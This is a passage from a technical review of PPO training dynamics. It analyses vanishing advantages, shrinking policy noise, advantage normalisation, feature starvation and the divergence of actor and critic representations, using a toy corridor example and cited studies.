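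The third theorem says that the approximate rank of the Hessian, meaning the number of directions that account for most of the curvature, falls to at most *n* × *N* as σ goes to zero. Here *n* is the number of action dimensions and *N* the number of samples in a batch. A few directions would then be very steep and the rest comparatively flat, and no single learning rate suits both. Grieco and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but they proved an upper bound and did not measure the rank. In their robot-arm task, *n* is 7 and a minibatch holds 24,576 samples, which puts the bound at 172,032. The actor has only about 6,700 weights, so its Hessian could never have had a rank that high, and the bound rules out nothing there. (The rank of the actor's features is a different quantity, which researchers have measured directly.)

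The evidence for the other two effects is better. Grieco and colleagues trained the simulated arm, a Franka Emika Panda with seven joints, to move its gripper to a target position and orientation. They trained it for 5,000 iterations with 30 random seeds and reset σ to its starting value every 500 iterations. The resets changed σ abruptly while the network's weights changed slowly, which separated the effect of σ from that of training time. The gradient's length grew on average as σ to the power −1.24, and the sharpness as σ to the power −2.20. The theorems require exponents of at least 1 and 2 in size. By these fits, a fall in σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the gradient 17 times as long and the loss nearly 160 times as sharp. Other factors also contributed, since at equal σ the fitted sharpness was nine times as high in the last cycle as in the first.

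To see whether this affects learning, they used Slippery Ant, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction of the ground changes every 2 million steps. Earlier work had found that standard PPO eventually collapses on it, and that a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) prevents the collapse. Grieco and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 seeds and recorded σ, which the earlier comparison had left out. The methods that avoided collapse were the ones that kept σ from shrinking.

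Grieco and colleagues also gave standard PPO the σ schedule recorded from the L2 runs, without penalizing the weights. Its reward was comparable to that of the L2 runs, and the final policies scored the same when the agents always took the mean action. In another experiment, they let σ collapse as in standard PPO but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse in reward, but the agents levelled off slightly above 2,000, whereas the successful methods reached about 4,000. Oversized updates therefore explain the crash but not the whole failure to adapt. An agent with a tiny σ also tries too few different actions to discover how to walk on new ground. Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain the success of these methods, which is a strong claim to draw from one benchmark.

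They then tested adaptation on a real arm. After the initial training, they locked the arm's first joint in simulation and trained for another 500 iterations, either with an entropy bonus of strength 0, 0.001 or 0.01, or with a single reset of σ to 1. For each method, they took the policy with the median reward after 100 of these iterations and tested it on the real arm with 50 target points. On a score where a perfect reach earns 0.1, the policy from the reset averaged 0.045, while those trained with bonuses of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 averaged −0.013, −0.012 and −0.009. The statistical tests are very significant, but they compare 50 points from one policy per method, so they do not capture how much policies from the same method differ. The simulation results include this variation because they use 30 seeds, and the reset had a clear advantage there too.

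In these experiments, a near-deterministic actor loses much of its ability to learn. Raising σ restores that ability, so the weights cannot be the only cause. This partly supports the conjecture's first step, since the gradients carry less information. It does not support the claim that the features stay fixed, because an actor with large, noisy gradients keeps changing.

### Normalised advantages and the critic's errors

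Many PPO implementations rescale each batch of advantages. This does the most harm when the true advantages have shrunk below the critic's error, because the rescaling then mostly amplifies that error.

Suppose the actor in the corridor goes right with probability 0.999 in every cell, and the critic is slightly wrong: it predicts 0.83 for cell 4 and 0.88 for cell 5, where the true values are about 0.81 and 0.90. Its prediction for cell 6 is right. With λ = 0, in a batch with no left moves and equal numbers of visits to the three cells, the advantage estimates for going right are:

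| Cell | True advantage | Estimate | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.0002 | −0.038 | −1.33 |
| 5 | +0.0002 | +0.020 | +1.08 |
| 6 | +0.0002 | 0 | +0.25 |

Going right is the best action in all three cells, but the critic's errors alone make the update discourage it in cell 4 and encourage it in the other two. Normalising makes the estimates about 42 times larger. If the critic's errors shrink tenfold, the raw estimates do too, but the normalised estimates stay the same, so the actor's updates remain just as noisy.

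How far this moves the actor depends on the policy. In a tabular softmax, a sample of the favoured action still changes its own logit by only 1 − p, or a thousandth, of its normalised advantage. A Gaussian policy has no such protection, and multiplies the error by 1/σ. The optimiser matters too. PPO usually runs with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a gradient that has become uniformly a thousand times smaller produces steps of almost the same length. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, Adam at its usual settings still moves that weight by about a quarter of the learning rate at a typical step. (Adam adds a small constant to the divisor, so extremely small gradients do eventually produce smaller steps.)

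The likely result is drift. If the noise makes the actor less certain in cell 4, it samples left more often, and the large negative advantage of those moves corrects it. There is no such correction where two actions are about equally good, or where the features change without affecting the agent's choices. An actor could therefore keep one behaviour for a long time while the features behind it drift.

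Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue against normalising advantages because it keeps the updates from shrinking as the policy approaches the optimum. Near the optimum, the advantages and their spread should both fall towards zero, so that the policy stops changing. Subtracting the mean also turns any positive advantage below the batch average into a negative one. They tested the argument by training a small language model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With normalisation, the size of the normalised advantages grew during training. Without it, the advantages stayed small and stable, the training reward was comparable, and the model did better on a separate set of competition problems.

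Removing normalisation gave only a modest gain on a larger set of about 40,300 problems. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because training had not yet converged, which fits their argument, since normalising should do the most harm when little is left to learn. Their experiments recorded rewards and advantages, which support the claim about noisy updates but don't show what happened to the features.

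*Muesli* (2021), which introduced an algorithm tested on Atari games, also divides advantages by an estimate of their standard deviation. It notes that the normalised advantages do not become small even near the optimum, and relies on a falling learning rate for convergence. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) instead sets a minimum for the divisor that scales with the average return, which keeps the advantages bounded as the returns in a batch become identical.

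The spread of the advantages doesn't always fall during training. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, recorded it before normalisation in simulated robotics tasks. In some tasks it dropped quickly and then levelled off, and in others it rose gradually. Normalising improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that normalisation harmed agents learning to navigate to a point, and traced the early harm to dividing by a small spread at the start of training, when the advantages were still tiny. The amount of noise therefore depends on the size of the advantages relative to the critic's error, and that ratio can be low early in training as well as late.

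### Reinforcement without limit

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that a fluctuating value estimate lets a single kind of reward strengthen an action repeatedly, without limit, which is the opposite of a vanishing signal. They use "mode collapse" to mean that a policy ends up putting all its probability on one output.

In their example a language model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The policy starts at even odds and the value estimate at 0. After each episode the algorithm adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word, and then sets the value estimate to the reward it has just seen, which amounts to a learning rate of 1 for the critic. Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts the estimated value of the chosen action, Q(s,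 a), in place of the value of the state, V(s). For the same four episodes the two rules give:

| Episode | Word | Ordinary advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | ACTDE advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 0.73 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.82 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.62 |

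Under the ordinary rule, each switch from one word to the other widens the gap between the logits by another 0.5, so the probability of "wedding" tends to 1. Under ACTDE, each word adds its reward to its logit once, after which there is nothing more to correct, and the policy settles at a softmax of the rewards. With rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, the policy would end up choosing cookies 73 per cent of the time under ACTDE and almost always under the ordinary rule.

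TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn see reward as shaping the computations inside a network, not as stating what is best, so they want a reward to change a model by a finite amount. They tested ACTDE on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with rewards that made alternating between cooperation and defection the best strategy. PPO learned to alternate almost at once and put nearly all its probability on that strategy, with or without normalised advantages. ACTDE didn't collapse, but its results varied between trials. The model first alternated with high probability, then drifted slowly back towards a more even mixture. The researchers leaned towards thinking it was converging on a uniform policy, which would ignore the rewards, and said this would be disappointing. They also tried pretrained language models on a text adventure, but the models never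 learned to play, so there was nothing to compare.

In the comments on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, one reader objected that the definition of the advantage is correct and that the learning rate of 1 causes the oscillation. The reader also attributed mode collapse to too little exploration rather than to oscillating values. The reply was that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate. The post concedes that a decaying rate would probably remove the unlimited growth in logits, though a constant rate below 1 would not.

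Let *p* be the probability of "wedding". The policy switches from "wedding" to "party" with probability p(1−p) per episode, and back again with the same probability, so the gap between the logits grows by p(1−p) on average. If the critic's estimate were exact, the gap would grow at the usual softmax rate of 2p(1−p)D, which for D = 0.5 is also p(1−p). The fluctuating estimate therefore adds noise to the gap's growth but doesn't speed it up. The gap grows without limit in both cases because "wedding" really does earn more, so the objective keeps increasing as p approaches 1.

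The growth also slows near certainty, as it does for any softmax policy, and reaching a gap of 10 takes about 22,000 episodes. Unlimited reinforcement is therefore compatible with vanishing advantages, and in this example the two terms describe the same process.

### The entropy bonus as a floor

An entropy bonus stops this unlimited growth. It keeps σ from shrinking to zero, just as it holds a softmax policy at a finite logit gap. The entropy of a Gaussian policy is log σ plus a constant, so with a bonus of strength τ, the policy in the example with reward −(a − 1)² settles at σ = √(τ/2), which is about 0.07 for τ = 0.01 and 0.02 for τ = 0.001. The bonus pushes log σ up at a constant rate however small σ becomes, so it can also widen a policy that has already narrowed, unlike a bonus on a saturated softmax.

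Normalising advantages complicates the choice of τ. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the claim that normalising makes it easier to find one τ that suits many environments, since the reward scale no longer matters. But within a single run, dividing by a shrinking spread makes the reward difference grow relative to a fixed bonus. For two actions whose rewards differ by D, with p = 0.999 and an exact critic, the spread is 0.032D, so the normalised difference is about 32 whatever D is. The bonus would need τ = 4.6 to balance it, compared with 0.14 without normalisation when D = 1.

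## What actor and critic can still learn after the policy settles

When a policy settles, its advantages shrink or turn to noise, but they train only the actor. The critic learns from its own prediction error, so it may keep improving. Whether it learns something about the goal that the actor hasn't depends on what it still predicts badly and on which features each network has access to.

### The critic's gradient

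For one state, with a target G computed from the rewards that followed, the gradient of the critic's squared error with respect to one of its weights *w* is

2 · (V(s) − G) · ∂V(s)/∂w.

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the last factor is how much the prediction changes with the weight. Neither contains the probability of an action, whereas the actor's gradient has π(a|s) as a factor. A critic that is wrong by 0.5 therefore gets the same correction whether the actor chose its action with probability 0.6 or 0.999.

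When a critic stores a separate value for each state, each visit to a state removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error in its value. At a step size of 0.1 (with the factor of 2 absorbed into it), 0.9ⁿ of the error remains after *n* visits, which is below 1 per cent after 44. If an actor chooses the better of two actions with p = 0.999 and their rewards, which differ by 1, then swap, it needs about 5,060 exact gradient steps at the same step size to return to even odds.

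The policy affects the critic indirectly, by determining the states in the batch and the returns that follow them. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the critic's task as tracking, because the critic's best weights move whenever the actor changes. If the target for a state moves steadily by a small amount per visit, a tabular critic with step size 0.1 trails it by about ten times that amount. When the actor stops changing, the target stops too and the critic catches up. In a deterministic environment, a near-deterministic actor also produces nearly the same return every time, so the critic's targets are less noisy.

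The critic can keep learning after the actor settles, but its average gradient falls to zero once its predictions match the average returns, and those averages stop changing when the actor settles. If the returns are random, individual updates don't fade, so the critic's weights can keep moving late in training even though it has nothing left to learn. In a tabular critic with a step size of 0.1, each entry keeps fluctuating with about a nineteenth of the variance of the returns.

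The other limit is that the critic is trained only on states that the policy visits. In the corridor, an actor that goes right with probability 0.999 steps into cell 3 about once in 1,000 episodes, so 44 updates take about 44,000 episodes for cell 3 and about 44 million for cell 2. Suppose the critic learned that cell 3 was worth 0.61 before the actor had settled on going right in cell 4. The true value is now 0.73, because the actor reliably turns round and walks to the coin, but the critic's estimate will stay out of date for a long time. A neural critic generalises from the visited cells, which may make the estimate better or worse.

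Su and colleagues' guarantees depend on coverage in a similar way. The analysis assumes that the policy gives every relevant action at least some minimum probability, and one error term in the bound for the actor grows with the inverse square of that minimum. At a minimum of 0.001, the factor is a million. The bounds are therefore weakest for near-deterministic policies, but they are conservative, so this doesn't show that training fails for such policies.

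### An actor with two features

A table of logits has no features, so it can't show whether an actor keeps relying on the wall. The simplest actor that can has one feature for the right-hand wall and one for the coin. Let the gap between its logits for right and left be

x = a·W + b·C,

where W and C are the strengths of the two features, meaning how large a number the network produces for each, and *a* and *b* are the actor's weights on them. C is positive when the coin is to the right and negative when it is to the left. In training, both are always positive.

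The gradient on *x* is p(1−p)D, where D is again the difference between the rewards of the two actions. The weight *a* grows at W times this gradient, and *b* at C times it. The gradient vanishes as the actor becomes certain, but it is a factor in both rates, so their ratio stays W to C. If both weights start at zero, *a* and *b* have this same ratio from the first step on, and the coin always contributes C²/(W² + C²) of the logit gap.

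Suppose the wall feature has strength 1 and the coin feature 0.5, so the coin contributes 20 per cent of the logit gap. When the actor goes right with probability p = 0.999, the gap is 6.9, with 5.5 from the wall and 1.4 from the coin. If an experimenter then moves the coin to the left, the coin's contribution changes sign, the gap falls to 4.1, and the actor still goes right with probability 0.98. If training had stopped at p = 0.9, that probability would be 0.79. Saturation makes the actor more certain off-distribution, but the stronger feature determines its preferred direction at any entropy.

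The result changes if the actor can't use the coin at first. In a deep network, the coin may be visible on the screen for a long time before any layer turns it into a usable feature. Suppose both features have strength 1, but the coin feature appears only after the actor has reached some level of certainty from the wall alone. From then on, the two weights grow equally fast, so the wall's weight keeps its lead. When the coin moves to the left, the two contributions subtract, and the remaining gap is exactly the gap that existed when the coin feature appeared.

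| Certainty when the coin becomes readable | Coin's share of the logit gap at the end of training | Probability of walking away from a coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 39% | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 27% | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 15% | 0.999 |

Here the learning rate times the number of training steps is 10,000, and D = 1. No amount of further training on the same levels changes the last column.

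If the coin feature is twice as strong as the wall feature, it eventually overtakes it. The actor takes about 70 time units to become undecided about a coin on the left if the coin became readable at 0.9, about 42,000 at 0.99 and about 20 million at 0.999. This is the clearest case of the conjecture's third step, because a better feature exists and the vanishing gradient keeps the actor from using it.

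These times assume plain gradient steps. Adam largely cancels the shrinking of the gradients, so with exact gradients the time to catch up grows roughly in proportion to the wall's lead, and starting from 0.999 takes only about three times as long as starting from 0.9. Noise in the advantages would remove much of this benefit.

### Starved features and slow drift in classifiers

Researchers have studied the same competition between features in classifiers. Cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss, gives the correct class's logit a gradient of 1 − *p*. The actor's gradient of *p*(1 − *p*)*D* is nearly proportional to this when *p* is close to 1, so a confident classifier and a confident actor slow down in the same way as they learn a redundant feature.

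Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the effect gradient starvation. They analysed a network with one hidden layer under strong simplifying assumptions. Every example of a class contains one feature, a fraction λ also contain a second, and either feature identifies the class perfectly. Once the network gets the right answer from the common feature, the error on those examples is small, so they provide little gradient for learning the rarer one. They proved that the rarer feature's logit can be at most λ times that of the common one. If the network is 99.99 per cent confident on the common feature and λ is 0.1, its confidence on the rarer feature alone is at most 72 per cent. At λ = 0.01 the limit is 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

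In the corridor, this corresponds to levels where the wall is always in view and the coin is only sometimes in view. If the coin is in view in every level, λ is 1 and under the bound the coin has no disadvantage, which matches the two-feature actor.

They also trained a standard deep network to tell cats from dogs after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly, but only 43.2 per cent of the unaltered ones. The network clearly relied on brightness, but it may also have learned weaker features. Brightness varies in ordinary photographs too, and could have outweighed those features.

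Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features in a simplified, nearly linear network with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. In an example with two classes of points on a plane, the researchers moved the classes slightly apart so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then learned to use only the horizontal position, although the vertical position was also informative. Longer training, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not change this.

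"Gradient Starvation" introduces a penalty on the squared logits, called spectral decoupling. In the paper's analysis, the penalty removes the coupling between features, so a strong feature no longer suppresses a weak one. Applied to an actor, it would also limit how certain the policy can become. An experimenter who used it and saw the coin's influence grow could not tell whether the cause was the decoupling or the less certain policy.

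Starvation by this definition is a competition that runs throughout training and doesn't require a late freeze. A confident classifier gets a nearly full-size gradient from an example whose label contradicts it, whereas a confident actor that is wrong gets almost none because it rarely tries the alternative. The supervised results therefore describe how an actor treats a redundant feature, but they understate how hard it is for the actor to correct a mistake.

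A confident classifier also keeps changing. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. The weights grow without limit, in proportion to log *t* after *t* steps. Their direction, which determines the classifications, converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The loss falls as 1/*t*, but for almost all data sets the distance to that final direction falls only as 1/log *t*, so halving the distance reached after *t* steps takes about *t*² steps in total. An actor whose gradients have almost vanished can still change the balance of its features, but so slowly that an experimenter would probably mistake this for no change.

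The two-feature actor shows how slow this is. If the coin became readable at p = 0.999, its share of the logit gap tends to 50 per cent, but it reaches 25 per cent only after about 500,000 units of training and 40 per cent only after about 500 trillion.

Larger steps help in principle. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that step sizes that compensate for the vanishing gradient improve the convergence rate from 1/log t to log(t)/√t for a linear model with an exponential loss. Their result assumes exact gradients, whereas an actor that normalises its advantages to enlarge small gradients also enlarges the critic's errors. Soudry and colleagues note that the final direction is specific to gradient descent and changes under Adam.

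*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports that a class of deep networks also converges to a solution of the corresponding margin problem from any starting point, provided the loss becomes small enough. It cautions that results about infinite training time may not describe real networks, so the starting point may still matter. An actor's early features could likewise be decisive after any realistic amount of training despite being irrelevant in the limit.

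Soudry and colleagues point out that squared-error losses, like the critic's, have a minimum at finite weights, whereas the logistic loss on separable data does not. When the critic reaches its minimum, the average gradient is zero and learning stops. If there is nothing more to predict in the environment, the critic stops first while the actor continues to drift, which is the opposite of what the conjecture assumes.

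### Three positions for the coin

The corridor shows when the environment does leave something to predict. As before, the actor goes right in every cell except cell 4, where it goes right with probability *p*. The value of cell 4 depends on where the coin is:

| Position of the coin | Best move in cell 4 | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 0.999 | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
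| Cell 7, at the wall | Right | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cell 5, on the way | Right | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cell 3, on the left | Left | 0.50 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

If the coin is always at the wall, the critic needs to represent how far the agent still has to walk. The distance to the coin, the distance to the wall and the cell number all predict this equally well. The actor needs even less information, since a constant preference for going right is enough. So the critic holds more information than the actor, but neither needs to represent the coin.

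Now suppose that the coin lies in cell 5 in half of the levels and at the wall in the rest. A critic that ignores the coin predicts the average, 0.905, and is wrong by 0.095 every time, too low when the coin is near and too high when it is far. The critic can remove this error only by using the coin's position. The actor does not need the position, because going right is best in both kinds of level. This difference exists from the start of training, since the values of the two kinds of level already differ by 0.16 when the actor is undecided. Vanishing advantages do not cause it, and an entropy bonus would not remove it.

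*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes this asymmetry in Ninja, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of objects and the same right move, but a trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so discounting gives the two opening states different values. The opening screen doesn't show how long a level is, so the critic can predict the difference only from details such as the background colour. These details match the level's length only by coincidence in the training levels and have nothing to do with the goal.

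A critic's representation can even lack information the actor needs. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compact representation that supports the best policy has two states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The most compact representation for predicting returns has one state for each possible value, which depends on how many parts are left, so a good part and a defective one share a state when the same number of parts remain. An actor given only the second representation could do no better than reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the episode.

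In the corridor where the coin is sometimes on the way, the critic will probably still look as if it has the intended goal. If it has learned that value falls with distance to the coin, and an experimenter moves the coin to cell 3, it predicts a value of about 1. The actor, which never had to use the coin's position, walks away from the coin and earns nothing. The conjecture predicts this disagreement, but it can arise without saturation, and the critic's high value estimate is an extrapolation that was never tested in training.

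Training on such levels removes that appearance. Suppose the coin starts to appear in cell 3 in half of the levels, after the actor has reached p = 0.999 from the wall alone. One left turn would now reach the coin, but the actor takes it once in a thousand tries and needs thousands of gradient steps to learn to turn left. The critic needs about 44 visits to learn that these levels yield almost no reward. It has to use the coin's position, since nothing else distinguishes these levels from the others, which yield 0.81. Its prediction then falls when the coin moves to the cell beside the agent, whereas the prediction of a critic with the intended goal would rise. The critic's value for these levels rises towards 1 only once the actor has learned to turn left, so it lags behind the actor's change of goal.

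How long the actor takes depends on how deterministic its policy is in the new levels, and the policy can be much less deterministic there than in the old ones. If the actor could read both features from the beginning, and the coin was half as strong as the wall, it starts the new levels at p = 0.98. By the same formula as before, it needs about 360 steps to reach even odds instead of 5,060. If the two features were equally strong, it would start at even odds, and saturation in the old levels would not delay it.

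If the coin is missing from the critic's input, the critic predicts the average value of the two kinds of level, about 0.41. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) works through a similar small problem with an easy and a hard environment. Over 2,000 runs, a critic that could not distinguish the two approached the average of their values. This pushed the average advantage above zero in the easy environment and below zero in the hard one. An actor whose critic could tell the environments apart did better throughout training.

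Further training brings a PPO critic closer to the current policy's expected return in the states that policy visits. That return matches the value of the intended goal only where the actor already achieves the goal. An action-value critic is less restricted. In the levels with the coin in cell 3, Q(s, left) is 1 under any policy, so the critic can learn it after the actor has gone left a few times. PPO, however, doesn't estimate action values.

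### Shared layers

So far the actor and critic have had separate features. If they share layers, their losses are combined, and each shared weight receives the sum of their gradients. The objective in Schulman and colleagues' paper is the actor's term, minus the critic's squared error times a coefficient c₁, plus an entropy bonus. In a state with two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the actor's logit gradient at p = 0.999 is about 0.001. If c₁ is 0.5, a critic that is wrong by 0.1 has a gradient of 0.1 on its own output, a hundred times as large. The critic can therefore keep changing the shared features after the actor's gradient has nearly vanished.

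The actor's gradient does little to counter these changes. If an update to the shared layers lowers the actor's logit gap from 6.9 to 5.9, the probability of going right falls only from 0.999 to 0.997. The loss in return is tiny, and so is the gradient that would restore the gap. The features can thus change a lot while the agent's behaviour in training looks constant. This contradicts the conjecture's third step as stated, because the actor's features change after the policy settles.

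A weaker version of the step still holds for the actor's output weights. These weights receive only the actor's gradient, so they change slowly once the policy is nearly deterministic. If the critic learns a coin feature late in training, the feature becomes available when the actor can barely learn to use it, as in the bottom row of the table for the two-feature actor. This is harder to reach with separate networks, because the actor would have to learn the feature from its own vanishing gradient.

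The critic's updates can also change what the actor pursues without changing the actor's output weights. For example, if the actor relies on a shared feature for the wall, and training the critic reshapes that feature to respond to the coin as well, the actor will also respond to the coin. The training return would not reveal this while the coin and the wall are on the same side, and the change could as easily make the agent worse off-distribution as better.

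Garcin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect harm from shared layers in some cases. They prove an upper bound on the gap between an agent's returns in its training levels and in new ones. The bound grows with the square root of the information that the actor's features carry about which level the agent is in. Predicting values often requires this information, as in Ninja, and shared layers make it available to the actor. Because the result is only an upper bound, more of this information allows a larger gap but does not guarantee one.

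Sharing layers between the actor and critic also has benefits. Raileanu and Fergus argue that policy gradients are sparse and noisy, while the critic's loss provides denser, less noisy gradients for learning useful image features. But *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the shared layers have to serve several objectives whose gradients differ in size and direction.

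The actor can also interfere with the critic. *DNA* (2022) reports that the policy gradient is much noisier than the critic's gradient. In its illustration with two regression tasks, a joint network became worse at one task as the noise in the other grew, while two separate networks did not. If a settled actor's normalised advantages are mostly noise, a shared network passes that noise on to the features the critic uses.

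*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) controls when the critic can change the actor's features by alternating between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase. In the policy phase, the actor trains as in PPO and the critic trains in a separate network. In the auxiliary phase, an extra output on the actor's network learns to predict returns, so that network acquires features like the critic's. A penalty on changes in the action probabilities keeps the behaviour nearly the same. This works because a network can learn new features without changing its policy.

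"Phasic Policy Gradient" also tests a version with a single network, which blocks the critic's gradient at the last shared layer during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase. This version performed almost as well as the one with two networks. A researcher could test the conjecture in a similar way, by blocking the critic's gradient after the policy has settled in some runs and not in others, and then checking whether the actor's features or its response to a moved coin differ.

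Raileanu and Fergus trained the actor's network to predict the advantage of the action taken instead of the value of the state, because advantages depend less on the length of the level. But the advantages of the actions taken approach zero as the policy settles, so this signal fades and would not keep reshaping the features late in training as a value loss can.

When the actor and critic are fully separate networks, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates. Garcin and colleagues distinguish two ways it might do so: by leading the actor to states that carry more information about value, or by training the actor's own layers to extract that information. Their measurements in PPO support the first. This effect weakens when a softmax policy settles, because small updates to a nearly deterministic actor hardly change which states it visits.

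## Measurements of actor and critic networks during and after training

The two-feature actor and the corridor critic show what could happen inside the networks. No one appears to have observed a real actor's features settling while its critic's features kept improving. The closest evidence comes from studies of trained networks and of networks losing the ability to learn. Some of it fits the conjecture, but in several experiments the actor's features changed drastically late in training, and in others it was the critic that stopped learning.

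### What finished actors and critics encode

Garcin and colleagues, whose assembly-line example showed that the best features for an actor and for a critic can differ, also looked for such differences in trained agents. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is entropy, and it is zero when the two quantities are independent.

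Researchers trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, using 200 training levels per game. In some agents the actor and critic shared one network, and in others they had separate networks. At the end of training, the researchers sampled 4,096 time steps from each agent's play and estimated four quantities. In the table, Z is a network's features at one step, Z′ its features at the next step, L the level, V the return the agent went on to collect, and A the action it took. The percentages are changes relative to the features of a shared network.

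| Measure | What the features reveal if it is high | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V) | How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Which action led from one step to the next | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The last row follows from what a critic has to predict. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so features that predict value at one step carry a lot of information about the next step. In the corridor, the critic predicts 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and each value determines the one after it. An actor only needs features that identify the right action, and in most games the current action carries little information about the next one.

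The critic's extra information about the level could come from memorising levels. Suppose the corridor has 200 versions, each with its own background colour, and the coin is in cell 5 in half of them and at the wall in the rest. A critic that represents only the coin's position has a mutual information of ln 2, or 0.69, with the level. A critic that has memorised which background goes with which value could have as much as ln 200, or 5.3. Both predict the value of the starting cell perfectly and have the same mutual information with it, 0.69. Memorising would therefore raise I(Z; L), but a critic that represents a goal whose position varies between levels would also score higher than an actor that ignores it. If memorising is the main cause, a critic from late in training contains more detail about the level than an early one but is no better a guide to the goal.

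The two networks differ much less in what they encode about value than about level identity. Garcin and colleagues calculated how much of the information in the observations each network's features retained. The separate actor retained about 90 per cent of the value information and the separate critic 94 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. For level identity, the figures were 52 and 88 per cent. Features shared by the actor and critic retained 89 per cent of the value information, so the actor's 37 per cent gain came from the states the agent visited rather than from better extraction.

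The actor retains nine-tenths of the available value information, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the conjecture, in which the actor lacks the critic's information about reward. But the measurement can't identify the goal that either network represents, because it uses the training levels. If the coin is always at the wall in those levels, features for the distance to the coin and features for the distance to the wall have the same mutual information with value. Mutual information also includes information in the features that the output layer doesn't use.

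The training schedule also complicates the comparison. In the Procgen agents with separate networks, the critic made nine passes through each batch and the actor made one, while a shared network made three. Extra updates can add information about levels. Garcin and colleagues found that in Phasic Policy Gradient, which periodically trains the actor's network to predict returns, the actor's information about levels rose mainly because of the additional gradient updates. But the number of passes is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they report the same kind of specialisation across their benchmarks, including simulated robotics tasks in Brax, where each network made one pass.

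Actors that retained more level information did not always perform worse. Actors trained with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) retained about 75 per cent of the available level information, compared with 52 per cent under PPO, but PPG still performed better. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to PPG's much larger and more varied batches, which help the actor learn facts about value that hold across levels.

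Each agent was measured only once, at the end of training, so the results can't show when its features stopped changing. The same numbers could come from an actor whose features settled in the first tenth of training or from one whose features were still changing at the last step. The difference between actor and critic could also have existed from the start, as the assembly-line argument would predict, since the two networks have different tasks throughout training.

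### Feature rank and lost capacity in PPO

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, followed PPO networks with separate actors and critics throughout training on six Atari games and four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained each robot with two kinds of hidden unit, which makes eight robot tasks.

To measure feature rank, the researchers recorded the activity of a network's last hidden layer over a batch of states and counted how many independent directions they needed to reproduce 99 per cent of its variance. A low count means the network represents many different states in nearly the same way. To measure capacity loss, which tests plasticity, they took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training), trained it for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network, and recorded the remaining error.

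For an actor, the capacity test resembles supervised learning because the imitation target gives a probability for every action. A saturated actor could therefore pass the test and still learn almost nothing from its advantages. Vanishing advantages weaken the training signal but do not necessarily reduce the network's plasticity, its ability to learn from that signal.

The actor's feature rank fell in five of the six Atari games and in seven of the eight robot tasks. Its capacity loss grew, most sharply around the point where the rank collapsed. The agent's performance also collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots. More passes through each batch made the collapse happen earlier, but with enough training it happened at every number of passes.

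In the game Phoenix, the critic still had varied features (a high rank) when the actor collapsed, so the critic was not driving the failure. This result most resembles the conjecture, but the critic's capacity loss was also growing, so the critic was becoming less able to learn new targets. In most environments, the critic's rank deteriorated after the policy's performance had fallen and rewards had become rarer. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare from the start, the critic's rank collapsed before the actor's.

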